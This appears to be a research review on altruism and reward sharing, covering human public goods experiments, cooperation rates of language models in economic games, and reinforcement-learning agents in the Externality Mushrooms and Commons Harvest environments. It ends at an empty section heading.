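Contributions mostly fell as the threshold rose. Subjects gave between 10.5 and 11.7 tokens in the three decisions with a threshold of 1/6, although a token cost them 3 cents in one decision and only 1 cent in the other two. The order isn't perfect, partly because the subjects cared how many people shared the benefit. They gave 14.5 tokens when each token brought 12 cents to one person, but only 10.6 when it brought 4 cents to each of three. They also gave more to a single recipient in the other two pairs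 of decisions that allow this comparison (11.7 against 10.7, and 7.7 against 4.9).

The threshold formula doesn't capture this difference because it includes only the others' total. When the actor gets no share, people would probably also give less if the same total went to more recipients.

### Altruism plus error

If every subject had the same weight on others and made no mistakes, each decision would have produced contributions of 0 or 25. Most subjects chose something in between. Goeree and colleagues therefore combined altruism with random error. In their model, the probability of contributing x tokens is proportional to

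exp(U(x)/μ),

where U(x) is the person's own earnings plus w times the others' earnings, and μ measures error. When μ is close to 0, people almost always make the choice they value most. When it is very large they choose almost at random, and the average contribution approaches 12.5 tokens.

The best fit has w = 0.10 and μ = 19, with earnings in cents. So a typical subject would give up at most 10 cents to raise other people's earnings by a dollar. In the decision where contributions averaged 4.9 tokens, each contributed token costs the subject 3 cents and brings the others 6 cents, which the subject values at 0.6 cents. Contributing all 25 tokens is therefore worth 60 cents less to the subject than contributing none, and is about 24 times less likely under the model. In the decision at the top of the table, contributing everything is worth 20 cents more than contributing nothing, and is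 about three times as likely.

A weight of 0.10 exceeds the threshold in only three of the ten decisions. In the other seven, any contribution counts as an error in the model, but altruism still makes that error more common by reducing the loss from it. Error without altruism would explain why contributions fell when they cost more, but not why they rose with the return to others, which doesn't affect a selfish person's earnings from contributing.

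The same fact is evidence against pure warm glow, meaning pleasure in giving regardless of what it achieves. Someone with only this motive would give as much when the others received 2 cents as when they received 6. A warm-glow model fitted the data worse than the altruism model. When Goeree and colleagues included both motives in one model, the weight on others was 0.14 and the warm-glow estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

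Subjects varied widely around the average. Three never contributed anything. The estimated weights for the other 29 ranged from about −0.5 to almost 0.5, although only one of the negative estimates was statistically significant. Only five subjects had an estimated weight above 1/3, the threshold for eating a blue mushroom instead of a red one, and four of those were also above the 0.375 needed for green. If these estimates are right, most of these students would have eaten red. The counts are rough because each person's estimate is based on only ten choices.

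### When contributors get nothing back

The own return in this experiment was never zero, so it doesn't test exclusion. The fitted model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose a token contributed in a group of four produces 8 cents in total. The model predicts a contribution of 6.4 tokens if all four share the 8 cents and 4.0 if only the other three do. If a token produces 16 cents, the predictions are 13.1 and 4.9, a much bigger drop, because the contributor now loses a share of 4 cents instead of 2. (The figures for exclusion come from putting an own return of zero into the model and are not published results.)

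In *Punishing free riders*, Shinada and Yamagishi (2007) had first-year students at Hokkaido University in Japan play a game once in anonymous groups of three. Each student had 800 yen and could contribute any part of it. For every yen contributed, the other two students each received a yen and the contributor received nothing. If all three contributed everything, each would end up with 1,600 yen instead of 800.

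Students who faced no threat of punishment gave 240 yen on average in one experiment and 238 in another, or about 30% of what they had. Individual contributions varied widely, with standard deviations of roughly 200 and 260 yen.

When people give up one yen to provide two yen to others, the threshold weight is 1/2. In the three American decisions with the same threshold, where contributors did get something back, students contributed 20%, 27% and 31% of the tokens. The similarity suggests that people respond to the price of helping, and that receiving no share deters them only by raising that price. However, the two groups were different students with different stakes. A direct test would have to give the same people both rules, with the same total value.

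Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, used exclusion in a repeated game they call the Mutual Aid game. A player who contributes one unit provides three units for the other players to divide, the same proportions as the blue mushroom. They cite a 1986 paper by Yamagishi as one of the game's earlier sources. Their real-life example is the "sick clubs" of nineteenth-century English workers, whose members paid to support whichever of them fell ill.

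The rule excluded contributors from a share of their own contributions because the number of players changed from round to round, and under equal division even a selfish player would have contributed when there were only two players. Leaving the contributor out preserved the dilemma at every group size.

The experiment divided 238 students in Vienna into communities of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds. Before each round, the students chose between a game without punishment, a game where contributors could fine free riders afterwards, a game with a punishment fund that players paid into beforehand, and not playing. In half the communities, the fund fined only players who hadn't contributed to mutual aid, and 49% of all decisions were to contribute, compared with 88% in the other half, where the fund also fined players who hadn't paid into it.

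People can therefore sustain high contributions without any direct return, but here they did so with sanctions. Students chose the game without punishment in only 12% of decisions in the first set of communities and 4.5% in the second. The overall contribution rates are therefore a poor guide to what they would give under exclusion alone. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's repeated game is a better guide because it had exclusion but no fines. Cooperation in that game was much rarer in large groups than in pairs.

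### Giving when others give

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to, so their decision depends on more than the two returns. Shinada and Yamagishi measured this indirectly by adding fines to their one-shot game. A fined student lost half of what they had kept, but even with the fine, a student who gave nothing ended up better off than one who gave everything.

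When only the participant could be fined, and knew that the other two had not been told about fines, the average contribution rose from 240 to 346 yen. When all three could be fined, it rose to 435 yen. The participant's own risk was the same in both cases, so the additional increase of about 90 yen probably reflects greater confidence that the others would contribute. The second experiment, in which students paid to fine one another, showed a similar pattern (238, 324 and 414 yen), although neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

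Conditional cooperation could still be just a habit of copying others. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) tested this in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* by varying c, the amount a contributor gave up. Participants in groups of four each had 20 tokens and stated how many they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. A contributed token always paid £0.40 to every member, including the contributor, so a and b stayed fixed.

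In the standard game, a kept token was worth £1, so a selfish person would contribute nothing. In another game, each extra token a participant kept was worth less than the one before. The first token contributed would have been worth only a penny if kept, the seventh 37 pence and the eighth 43 pence, so even a selfish person should contribute seven, whatever the others do. If the others contribute two on average, someone who copies them loses money and makes the rest of the group poorer. Two further games were similar, except that the best selfish contribution fell in one and rose in the other as the others contributed more.

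About a quarter of the participants matched the others' contributions almost exactly in the standard game. Most of these strong conditional cooperators also matched in the other games, but only when doing so increased the group's earnings. When matching would have hurt everyone, they switched to the contribution that was best for themselves. Confusion, simple imitation and warm glow do not easily explain this behaviour, which Fallucchi and colleagues interpret as following a social norm.

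A low return to the giver can reduce giving by more than the threshold weight suggests. It discourages people with little concern for others, and conditional cooperators then give less because those people have stopped. The Hokkaido fines show the reverse effect, in which conditional cooperators give more because others do.

Expected favours matter too. *Favor Trading in Public Good Provision* (Jacobson and Petrie, 2013) used the same token values and rotating Stakeholder (the member who earns most from each contribution) as Delaney and Jacobson's experiment, but with groups of five and no outsiders. Each contribution by any other member cost that member 1 cent and gave the rest of the group 6 cents.

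In one version, one member never got a turn as the Stakeholder. That person faced the same immediate returns as the other contributors but gave much less, because nobody could repay the favour with a larger return later. These members also did not reward people who had been generous to others. Members who were not the Stakeholder contributed 14% more when members could see who had given what and whose turn came next.

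Some cooperation doesn't seem to depend on expectations about what others will do. *Unrewarded Cooperation* (Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov, 2025) found high rates of cooperation in a game where neither choice was more beneficial, and could not explain them by excessive optimism about others. Cooperation fell when the researchers changed the payoffs.

### Language models in public goods games

Researchers can run the same games with language models by describing the rules in a prompt, and the results depend heavily on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including three public goods games with different returns. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People contribute 37.7% of their money on average in linear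 public goods games, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites.

Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The estimates for the largest models are less precise because those models played each game only once against each of several fixed strategies.

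Some of the models resemble conditional cooperators. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent had defected. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in either case.

Reasoning before answering can reduce cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a one-shot game with four players. Its cooperation fell by about 60% when it reasoned in five or six steps, and was 33% with 15 steps. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to free ride, while Llama 3.3 70B kept contributing a lot. But the effect isn't general. In Affonso's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time with or without extended reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only slightly less with it.

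Models can also behave differently from people over time. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a ten-round game in groups of four, where each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member. People in this game start by contributing about half their tokens and gradually give less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

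These models cooperated more when the prompt described a game of indefinite length than when it described one with a fixed end, but they didn't defect in the last round even when told it was the last. Teo concludes that they recognise the type of game and retrieve a suitable level of play, without working out what the particular situation calls for. This may not apply to stronger models. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten.

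If a model responds mainly to the type of game, changing the returns may have little effect on it. Existing studies provide little evidence on this because they pay the contributor and the other members equally:

- The prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) pays each of four players half of everything contributed.
- *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) has ten agents share a tripled pot, for a return of 0.3 each.
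- *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) and *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) also multiply the pot and divide it equally.

Some studies vary the return, but they change it equally for the contributor and everyone else. *Corrupted by Reasoning* varied the multiplier and found that the models' general tendencies persisted. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) used returns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 to test whether other changes to the experiment, such as asking agents what they expected from the group, had the same effect at each level. It found no evidence that the effects differed. In an experiment with people, raising the return from 0.4 to 0.8 increased contributions from 4.9 to 10.6 tokens, and the contributor's own return accounted for the whole increase. The language model studies kept the two returns equal, so they don't show whether the same is true of models.

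Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, used a task that comes closest to varying the actor's own share and the others' share separately. A model divides 100 points between itself and another agent 25 times, and the value of a point to each of them changes between rounds. The giver gets nothing from a point it gives away, so the task amounts to paying everyone but the actor in a group of two, with b and c varying. But Wang and colleagues used it to measure whether the choices were consistent with one another. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.99 out of 1, above the averages of 0.86 to 0.97 in comparable human experiments. An agent can score 1 by always keeping everything or by always being generous, so the score does not measure how much weight it puts on others.

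So no one has repeated Goeree and colleagues' comparison with language models in place of people in a public goods game. This would be simple to do, since the decision sheet is already a short text that states both returns. Adding decisions with an own return of zero would also test the effect of excluding the actor. The results would describe the models' own behaviour and could not replace the missing experiment with people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose language models underestimate how much human responses differ, even when they predict the average well, and the students differed a great deal in how much weight they gave to others.

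## What do learning agents choose when all the rules compete in one environment?

A learning agent in the mushroom game faces several sharing rules at once, because mushrooms of all four colours grow on the same map and the agent decides which to eat. In the experiments with people, each decision offered only one rule. Two research teams have tested whether sharing rewards leads agents to choose better for the group. Sharing raised the group's return by up to 79% in one version of the game and brought no benefit in the other.

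### Two versions of the game

The original Externality Mushrooms (Agapiou et al.) and the SocialJax version (Guo et al.) give the same rewards for red, green and blue mushrooms, but they differ in what an orange mushroom does and in how long an agent freezes while it digests.

| | Melting Pot | SocialJax |
|---|---|---|
| Steps frozen after red, green, blue | 0, 5, 10 | 10, 15, 20 |
| Orange mushroom | Costs the eater 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25 | Costs every agent 0.2 |
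| Red regrows | Probability 0.25 after any colour | Same |
| Green regrows | Probability 0.4 after green or blue | Same |
| Blue regrows | Probability 0.6 after blue | Same |
| Orange regrows | Always, after orange | Same |
| Steps before red, green, blue spoil | 75, 100, 200 | None listed |

Regrowth favours the colours that help the group, because eating blue can make red, green and blue mushrooms grow, while eating red only produces more red. But those colours also freeze the eater for longest. The difference in freezing time is greatest in Melting Pot, where an agent can eat red mushrooms without stopping.

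### Sharing helped in SocialJax

Guo and colleagues trained agents at the same five exchange ratios as in Coins, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (common reward). The middle columns below show the immediate reward an eater receives from each colour after the exchange, calculated from the payoffs.

| Exchange ratio | Red | Green | Blue | Return in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 232 |
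| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 342 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 415 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 410 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 398 |

The return peaked at a ratio of 0.5 and then changed little. This roughly fits the immediate rewards. Blue mushrooms overtake red ones at a ratio of 1/3 if all colours take equally long, and at exactly 0.5 with SocialJax's freezing times and 10 steps to find each mushroom.

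Immediate rewards explain the result at 0.25 less well. Red still gives the eater the largest reward at that ratio, so an agent that considered only immediate rewards would behave as it did under individual reward. Yet 60% of the total improvement had already happened. Something else must have made the other colours attractive, and regrowth is the obvious candidate.

Guo and colleagues also counted the blue mushrooms that agents ate under different training methods:

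| Training method | Blue mushrooms eaten |
|---|---|
| Individual reward | 4.07 |
| Common reward | 19.55 |
| Common evaluation network (MAPPO) | 22.96 |
| Social value orientation, target 0° | 0.02 |
| Social value orientation, target 90° | 12.33 |

In the first two methods, each agent learns separately with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. MAPPO adds a network that takes every agent's observations as input during training and estimates future reward. In the last two methods, each agent has a target angle for the others' reward relative to its own.

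Common reward made agents eat almost five times as many blue mushrooms, but blue probably accounts for only part of the higher return. In Coins, the counts and returns are on the same scale, since both were 164 under common reward. If the same is true here, the 15.5 extra blue mushrooms would account for about 46 of the 166 increase in return, and all the blue mushrooms together for about 59 of the 398 total under common reward. The rest of the increase would have to come from eating more green or red, or less orange.

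Although eating blue mushrooms is a sign of concern for others, the number eaten is a poor measure of how well the group is doing. For example, agents with a target of 90° ate a third fewer blue mushrooms than agents under common reward but had about the same return, 401.

### Sharing did not help in Melting Pot

Willis and colleagues used the original game in their study of Markov social dilemmas and found no benefit from sharing. They began with a single agent, then added others one at a time, up to five. At each stage the agents trained on their own rewards for 18 million steps. They then introduced reward exchange and increased it gradually until every agent received the same reward. They repeated the procedure from five random starting points.

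The group's total reward fell slightly as the agents shared more. The same procedure raised the total in two other games, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, so it could show a benefit from sharing.

To find out why the mushroom game was different, Willis and colleagues mixed two kinds of agents in groups of five. The "cooperators" had trained in a group that grew gradually, while the "defectors" had trained in a group of five from the start. Both had learned from individual reward only, so the labels refer to what the agents ate, not how they were rewarded. The cooperators ate more of the mushrooms that help the group, while the defectors ate almost nothing but red mushrooms.

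Agents generally earned more for themselves by cooperating. The group earned the most with four cooperators and one defector, but the researchers' definition of a social dilemma requires the group's total to always be higher when an agent cooperates. They concluded that Externality Mushrooms does not meet this definition.

They attribute this to regrowth, which makes green worthwhile even for a selfish agent. The later rewards arrive many steps after the act that caused them, so PPO has trouble connecting the two.

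Adding agents gradually avoids this difficulty. A lone agent receives 2 from a green mushroom, twice what it gets from red. In a pair it receives 1, the same as from red. By the time there are five agents and its share is only 0.4, the agent has had a long time to learn the delayed benefits of green mushrooms. Agents that start in a group of five get more immediate reward from red and settle on it, although each would earn more in total by switching to green.

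Eating a mushroom immediately affects the other players' rewards, which is why Agapiou and colleagues describe the game as one with immediate feedback. It also affects the food supply later, and in this experiment that delayed effect mattered more.

### How much freezing matters

The two versions could favour different colours simply because digestion takes different amounts of time. A rough calculation tests this idea. Suppose an agent needs t steps to find a mushroom of any colour. In Melting Pot, the rewards it produces for the whole group per step are

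- red: 1/t
- green: 2/(t + 5)
- blue: 3/(t + 10).

All three rates equal 0.2 when t is 5. Red is best for the group if mushrooms are closer than that, and blue is best if they are farther away. In SocialJax the rates are 1/(t + 10), 2/(t + 15) and 3/(t + 20), so blue is best at every t.

| Steps to find a mushroom (t) | Melting Pot: red, green, blue | SocialJax: red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.25 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.14 |
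| 5 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.07, 0.10, 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.10, 0.13, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.08 |

On a crowded Melting Pot map, a selfish agent that eats every red mushroom in reach could also be doing what is best for the group, in which case sharing rewards would not improve its behavior. In SocialJax, eating a red mushroom always helps the group less than something else the agent could do in the same time.

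(The Melting Pot figures depend on which description is right. With the longer freezes in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, red is best for the group when t is below 7.5 and blue is best above that. That paper also swaps the spoilage times of red and blue, although its experiments used the released game unchanged.)

The calculation assumes an endless supply of mushrooms, but t rises as agents eat them. It also ignores crowding. While one agent is frozen, another can eat the mushrooms nearby, so the group loses less from the freeze than the formula implies. If food is scarce enough, the best choice depends on the reward per mushroom rather than the reward per step, and that favours blue in both versions.

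The results of Willis and colleagues also show that freezing can't be the whole explanation. Their defectors ended up with low rewards, but they should have done well together if red were best for the group.

### How much regrowth matters

The description of the game in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* includes a detail that matters a lot here. Each red, green or blue mushroom an agent eats releases three red spores, and each spore grows with probability 0.25. Green and blue also release three green spores, which grow with probability 0.4, and blue releases a single blue spore. The expected number of new mushrooms is therefore:

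| Mushroom eaten | New red | New green | New blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A red mushroom doesn't quite replace itself. If agents eat only red, a stock of 100 lasts for about 400 mushrooms and then runs out. Green more than replaces itself and adds red as well. The group can keep the red supply steady by eating one green mushroom for every three red ones, because those four produce three new reds between them. (This assumes there is always room for new mushrooms and that agents eat them before they spoil.)

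The same numbers support the claim that a selfish agent does better by eating green. Eating either color leaves 0.75 new reds, but eating a green also leaves 1.2 new greens. These bring the agent 0.48 no matter who eats them, which raises the value of the original green mushroom from 0.4 to 0.88, compared with 1 for red. The greens that grow from those bring another 0.58, so green is ahead after two rounds of regrowth. This is a long delay for a learning program, because its rewards don't show that green was the better choice until then.

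Regrowth may also explain why the group did best with one defector. If all five agents preferred green, many of the new red mushrooms would spoil. One agent that prefers red can collect them without freezing, and because it has little competition, it never has to go far for the next one, which is when red gives the group the most per step. A second or third defector would have less to collect and would leave fewer agents to eat green. Willis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

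Guo and colleagues give the same regrowth probabilities for SocialJax as for Melting Pot, but they don't say whether each mushroom eaten also releases three spores. This matters because, if each mushroom eaten could produce only one new mushroom of each colour, a green one would leave an average of 0.4 new greens. Even counting all later regrowth, it would bring its eater a reward of only about 0.7, and a selfish agent would be right to prefer red. The game would then be a real dilemma in SocialJax but not in Melting Pot.

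### Selfish agents that had not learned to be selfish well

The studies also trained their selfish baseline agents differently. Willis and colleagues introduced sharing to agents that had already learned the value of green. Guo and colleagues do not describe gradually increasing the number of agents, so their agents under individual reward may, like the defectors in the other study, have eaten red because they had never discovered anything better.

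If so, both findings could be right. Sharing helps agents that have not yet learned the later benefit of eating green, because it shrinks red's immediate advantage. At an exchange ratio of 0.25, the eater gets 0.5 for red and 0.4 for green, so a small later benefit is enough to make green the better choice. This would also explain the large improvement at that ratio. Agents that already eat green don't need this help, and sharing makes their own rewards harder to interpret, which Willis and colleagues suggest is the reason for the slight decline they saw.

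Training agents in SocialJax on individual reward while gradually adding players could settle the question. If their return rose from 232 to around 400, the benefit of sharing in that game would come from making learning easier. If it stayed near 232, sharing would be resolving a conflict of interest. The reverse test would train Melting Pot agents on shared reward, starting in a group of five.

The main SocialJax runs use a single network for all the agents, while Willis and colleagues gave each agent its own. This difference probably matters little, because Guo and colleagues tried both arrangements and got almost identical learning curves.

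### Chicken, stag hunt or neither

Researchers also disagree about what kind of game this is. A selfish player should respond to its partner in opposite ways in two well-known games. In chicken, it should do the opposite of its partner, because the worst outcome is for both to defect. In a stag hunt, it should do the same as its partner, because cooperation earns a high reward only if both cooperate. For example, if the partner defects in one standard version of chicken, the player gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. In a standard stag hunt, it gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

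Agapiou and colleagues describe test scenarios that resemble the game of chicken. A newcomer joining four agents that prefer green should eat red whenever it can and green otherwise, since the others will keep the supply going. If the other four prefer red, the newcomer has to eat some green itself, or the mushrooms will run out and nobody will earn anything. It will probably still earn less than the others.

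The Schelling diagram by Guo and colleagues looks like a stag hunt, because an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated and better by defecting if some of them defected. But a table in the same paper lists the game under chicken. In the diagram by Willis and colleagues, agents generally did better by cooperating, whatever the others did. None of these matches the single-round calculation with red and green, in which defecting always gave 0.6 more reward.

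Both diagrams compare complete learned policies, but "cooperate" refers to a different policy in each, which explains part of the disagreement. In SocialJax, the cooperators had trained on common reward, so they often ate blue. A lone blue eater among defectors feeds everyone else and gets nothing for it, so defecting is the better choice. In the study by Willis and colleagues, the cooperators were selfish agents that had learned to eat green, which gives an immediate reward of 0.4 and keeps the food growing, so an agent can benefit from cooperating this way even when no one else does.

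The payoffs make it harder to explain why an agent does better by cooperating when all the others cooperate. In a single round, an agent that eats red among four blue eaters earns 4, but it would earn only 3 by eating blue. Over a whole episode, though, an agent that stops eating blue reduces everyone's future supply of mushrooms, including its own. Defectors may also do poorly on a map full of blue and green mushrooms because they learned their policy among other defectors.

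### Giving agents a target for others' rewards

Social value orientation is a psychology term for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. Researchers express it as an angle. At 0° a person cares only about their own reward, at 90° they care only about other people's, and a negative angle means they are competitive.

There are at least two ways of turning the angle into a training signal, and they have very different effects. Guo and colleagues use it as a target. At each step, the method calculates an angle from the rewards,

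θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and trains the agent on

own reward − k × (distance between θ and the target angle),

where k sets the strength of the penalty. They first chose the best k with a target of 90°, then kept it fixed while they tried other targets.

| Target angle | Return in Mushrooms |
|---|---|
| 0° | 5.94 |
| 22.5° | 51 |
| 45° | 292 |
| 67.5° | 321 |
| 90° | 401 |

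The return of 5.94 at 0° is far below the 232 that agents earned under plain individual reward, because a target of 0° requires both that an agent earn a high reward and that the others get nothing.

The next table shows the signal for an agent in four situations, assuming k = 1 and angles in radians. (These are example settings, not the ones Guo and colleagues used for this game.)

| Event | θ | Target 0° | Target 45° | Target 90° |
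|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent eats red | 0° | 1 | 0.21 | −0.57 |
| The agent eats green | 45° | −0.39 | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| The agent eats blue | 90° | −1.57 | −0.79 | 0 |
| Another agent eats red | 90° | −1.57 | −0.79 | 0 |

For the agent's own meals, red is best at 0°, green at 45° and blue at 90°, as the targets' names suggest. The last row shows how the 0° agent differs from a selfish one. A selfish agent gains and loses nothing when another agent eats a red mushroom, but the 0° agent loses 1.57. If all five agents eat one red mushroom each at different times, the 0° agent gains 1 from its own and loses 6.3 from the other four.

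This doesn't fully account for a return near zero, since eating red still improves the agent's own signal. But other agents now cause most of the changes in that signal, and those changes are larger than the reward for the agent's own success, so it will find it hard to learn that eating is worthwhile. Eating also makes red mushrooms grow, and other agents will eat most of those. Similarly, in Coins, agents with a target of 0° collected only 20 coins of their own colour, compared with 101 under individual reward, and their return was 12 instead of 39.

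A comparison between targets of 0° and 90° therefore exaggerates the benefit of altruism. The return at 90° is 67 times the return at 0°, but only 1.7 times the return with individual reward. The method also depends on k. With angles in radians, blue beats red at a target of 90° only if k is above 0.64. Below that, an agent with an altruistic target would still choose red for its own reward.

### Groups with mixed orientations

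*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* uses the angle in a simpler way. The agent trains on a weighted sum,

cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × average reward of the others.

At 0° the second term disappears, so the agent is selfish. With five agents, the weight an agent puts on each other agent's reward, relative to its own, is a quarter of the angle's tangent. That weight is only 0.25 at 45°, and the agent values everyone's reward equally at about 76°.

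The researchers trained five agents together in Externality Mushrooms with angles of −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90°. By the same formula, the first four have weights of about −0.07, 0, 0.43 and 0.93, while the last counts only the others' rewards. The agents played with copies of themselves in half of the training episodes and with one another in the other half. For comparison, the researchers also trained five selfish agents.

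The selfish agents all ate the colours in similar proportions. In the mixed group, agents with high angles tended to eat more green and blue, while those with low or negative angles ate red and even some orange. So agents with different values can settle into different roles on the same map, although the experiment did not measure whether the mixed group earned more in total.

It is unclear why the agent ate orange mushrooms. In this version, eating one lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, freezes the agent and may destroy red mushrooms. An agent at −15° is only mildly hostile. It gains about 0.06 when another agent misses a red mushroom, but loses 0.97 when it misses one itself. Destroying a red mushroom is therefore worthwhile only if its own chance of eating that mushroom is below about 6%. The agent may have eaten orange mushrooms to punish others, or just by mistake.

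The researchers then tested whether practising with a varied group prepares a selfish agent for strangers. They froze the five agents and trained a new selfish agent to do as well as possible among them. They evaluated it alone among four cooperators, alone among four defectors, and together with a copy of itself among either three cooperators or three defectors. In each of these four situations, the best agent in the comparison scored 1 and the worst scored 0.

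| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained directly on the test situations | 0.900 |
| Trained with selfish partners at several stages of learning | 0.846 |
| Trained with mixed partners at several stages of learning | 0.764 |
| Selfish agent with no special training | 0.660 |
| Trained with fully trained mixed partners | 0.619 |
| Trained with fully trained selfish partners | 0.612 |
| Random | 0 |

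In this game, varying how much the partners cared about others made almost no difference when all of them were fully trained (0.619 against 0.612), and both scores were below that of an ordinary selfish agent. Agents did better when they also met earlier, less skilled versions of their partners, and selfish partners then helped more than partners with mixed values. Mixed values did help in the same study's version of the stag hunt, where agents that had trained with such partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

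## How much of their reward should agents share during training?

Reward exchange covers the range between individual and common reward. In a group of n, an agent that keeps a fraction s of its own reward trains on

s × (its own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

At s = 1, the agents share nothing. At s = 1/n, the coefficient on the others' rewards, (1 − 1/n)/(n − 1), is also 1/n, so every agent receives the average of all the rewards (common reward). The group's total is the same at every s, because the others receive whatever an agent gives away.

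An agent's choices depend on the ratio of the two coefficients, which is its weight on each other agent's reward:

w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s), or equivalently s = 1/(1 + (n − 1)w).

The same s therefore means different things in groups of different sizes.

| Weight on others (w) | s with 2 agents | s with 5 agents | s with 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
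| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1 (common reward) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

An agent that keeps half its reward values its partner's reward as much as its own in a pair, but in a group of seven it gives each other agent's reward only a sixth of the weight of its own.

OpenAI used a rule of this kind for OpenAI Five, the team of five programs that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Each program received 1 − τ of its own reward plus τ times the team's average, where τ was a setting called team spirit. With five programs, this is the same as reward exchange with s = 1 − 0.8τ. OpenAI began training with a low team spirit and raised it later, so that each program could first learn basic skills from a clearer signal.

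### The self-interest level

In their study of Markov social dilemmas, Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level, s*, as the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. When s* is high, a little sharing is enough. In a social dilemma, s* is at least 1/n, because under common reward an agent gains whenever the group does.

In a public goods game, as with the green mushroom, a player contributes if s is below the fund's multiplier divided by the number of players. Everyone gains equally from a contribution, so sharing rewards doesn't change those gains. It does reduce the contributor's loss, because the contributor would have kept only s of each dollar it gives up.

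Players can also cooperate partially. Willis and colleagues give the example of a fund that multiplies the first part of each contribution by more than the rest. Suppose there are five players, and the fund triples the first 50 cents of each contribution and doubles the rest. A player then contributes nothing if s is above 0.6, 50 cents if s is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the whole dollar if s is below 0.4.

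### Estimating the level by training agents

In a more complicated game, cooperating is a long sequence of moves that nobody can write down in advance, so Willis and colleagues estimated s* by experiment in two games with seven agents. In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples from six patches. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain in the patch, and an empty patch stays empty. In Clean Up, agents have to clean the water to make apples grow.

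As in the mushroom game, the Commons Harvest experiments started with selfish agents and added one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five or more picked the patches bare. Picking slows regrowth for everyone, so in a larger group each agent bears a smaller share of the harm it causes and has less reason to hold back.

The researchers then lowered s in nine steps, starting with a weight of 0.05 on others and ending with common reward. They estimated s* as the largest s at which the group's total reward was not significantly worse than the best total they measured. Starting with selfish agents makes this a demanding test, because if even these agents switch to cooperating, training probably can no longer settle into a selfish outcome.

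The table gives the group's total reward near the threshold, with the standard deviation across the five runs.

| s | Weight on others (w) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.2 | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 ± 45 | 4173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 ± 48 | 4613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 ± 30 | 4289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | 4313 ± 504 |

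Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward an agent can keep while still cooperating, at 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up. These shares are about twice the 0.14 that each of the seven agents would keep under common reward.

The Commons Harvest result is fairly clear. The total almost doubles between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29, and the large spread above that point suggests that only some runs had recovered. The Clean Up estimate is less certain. The researchers rejected s = 0.29 because its p-value was 0.06 and their cutoff was 0.1. With the more usual cutoff of 0.05, they would have accepted it, and the estimate would have matched the one for Commons Harvest.

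The order of the steps could also matter. Agents always reached the lower values of s after more training, so some of the recovery may be due to that extra training. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or more runs might change the numbers slightly.

Another experiment put agents that had only ever played alone straight into groups of seven. Without sharing, these agents did not learn to cooperate. They did learn to at s*, under common reward, and even at an s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. The self-interest level is therefore better understood as the amount of sharing that gets a group out of selfish habits it already has than as a strict limit on where agents can learn to cooperate.

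### Why sharing everything can do worse

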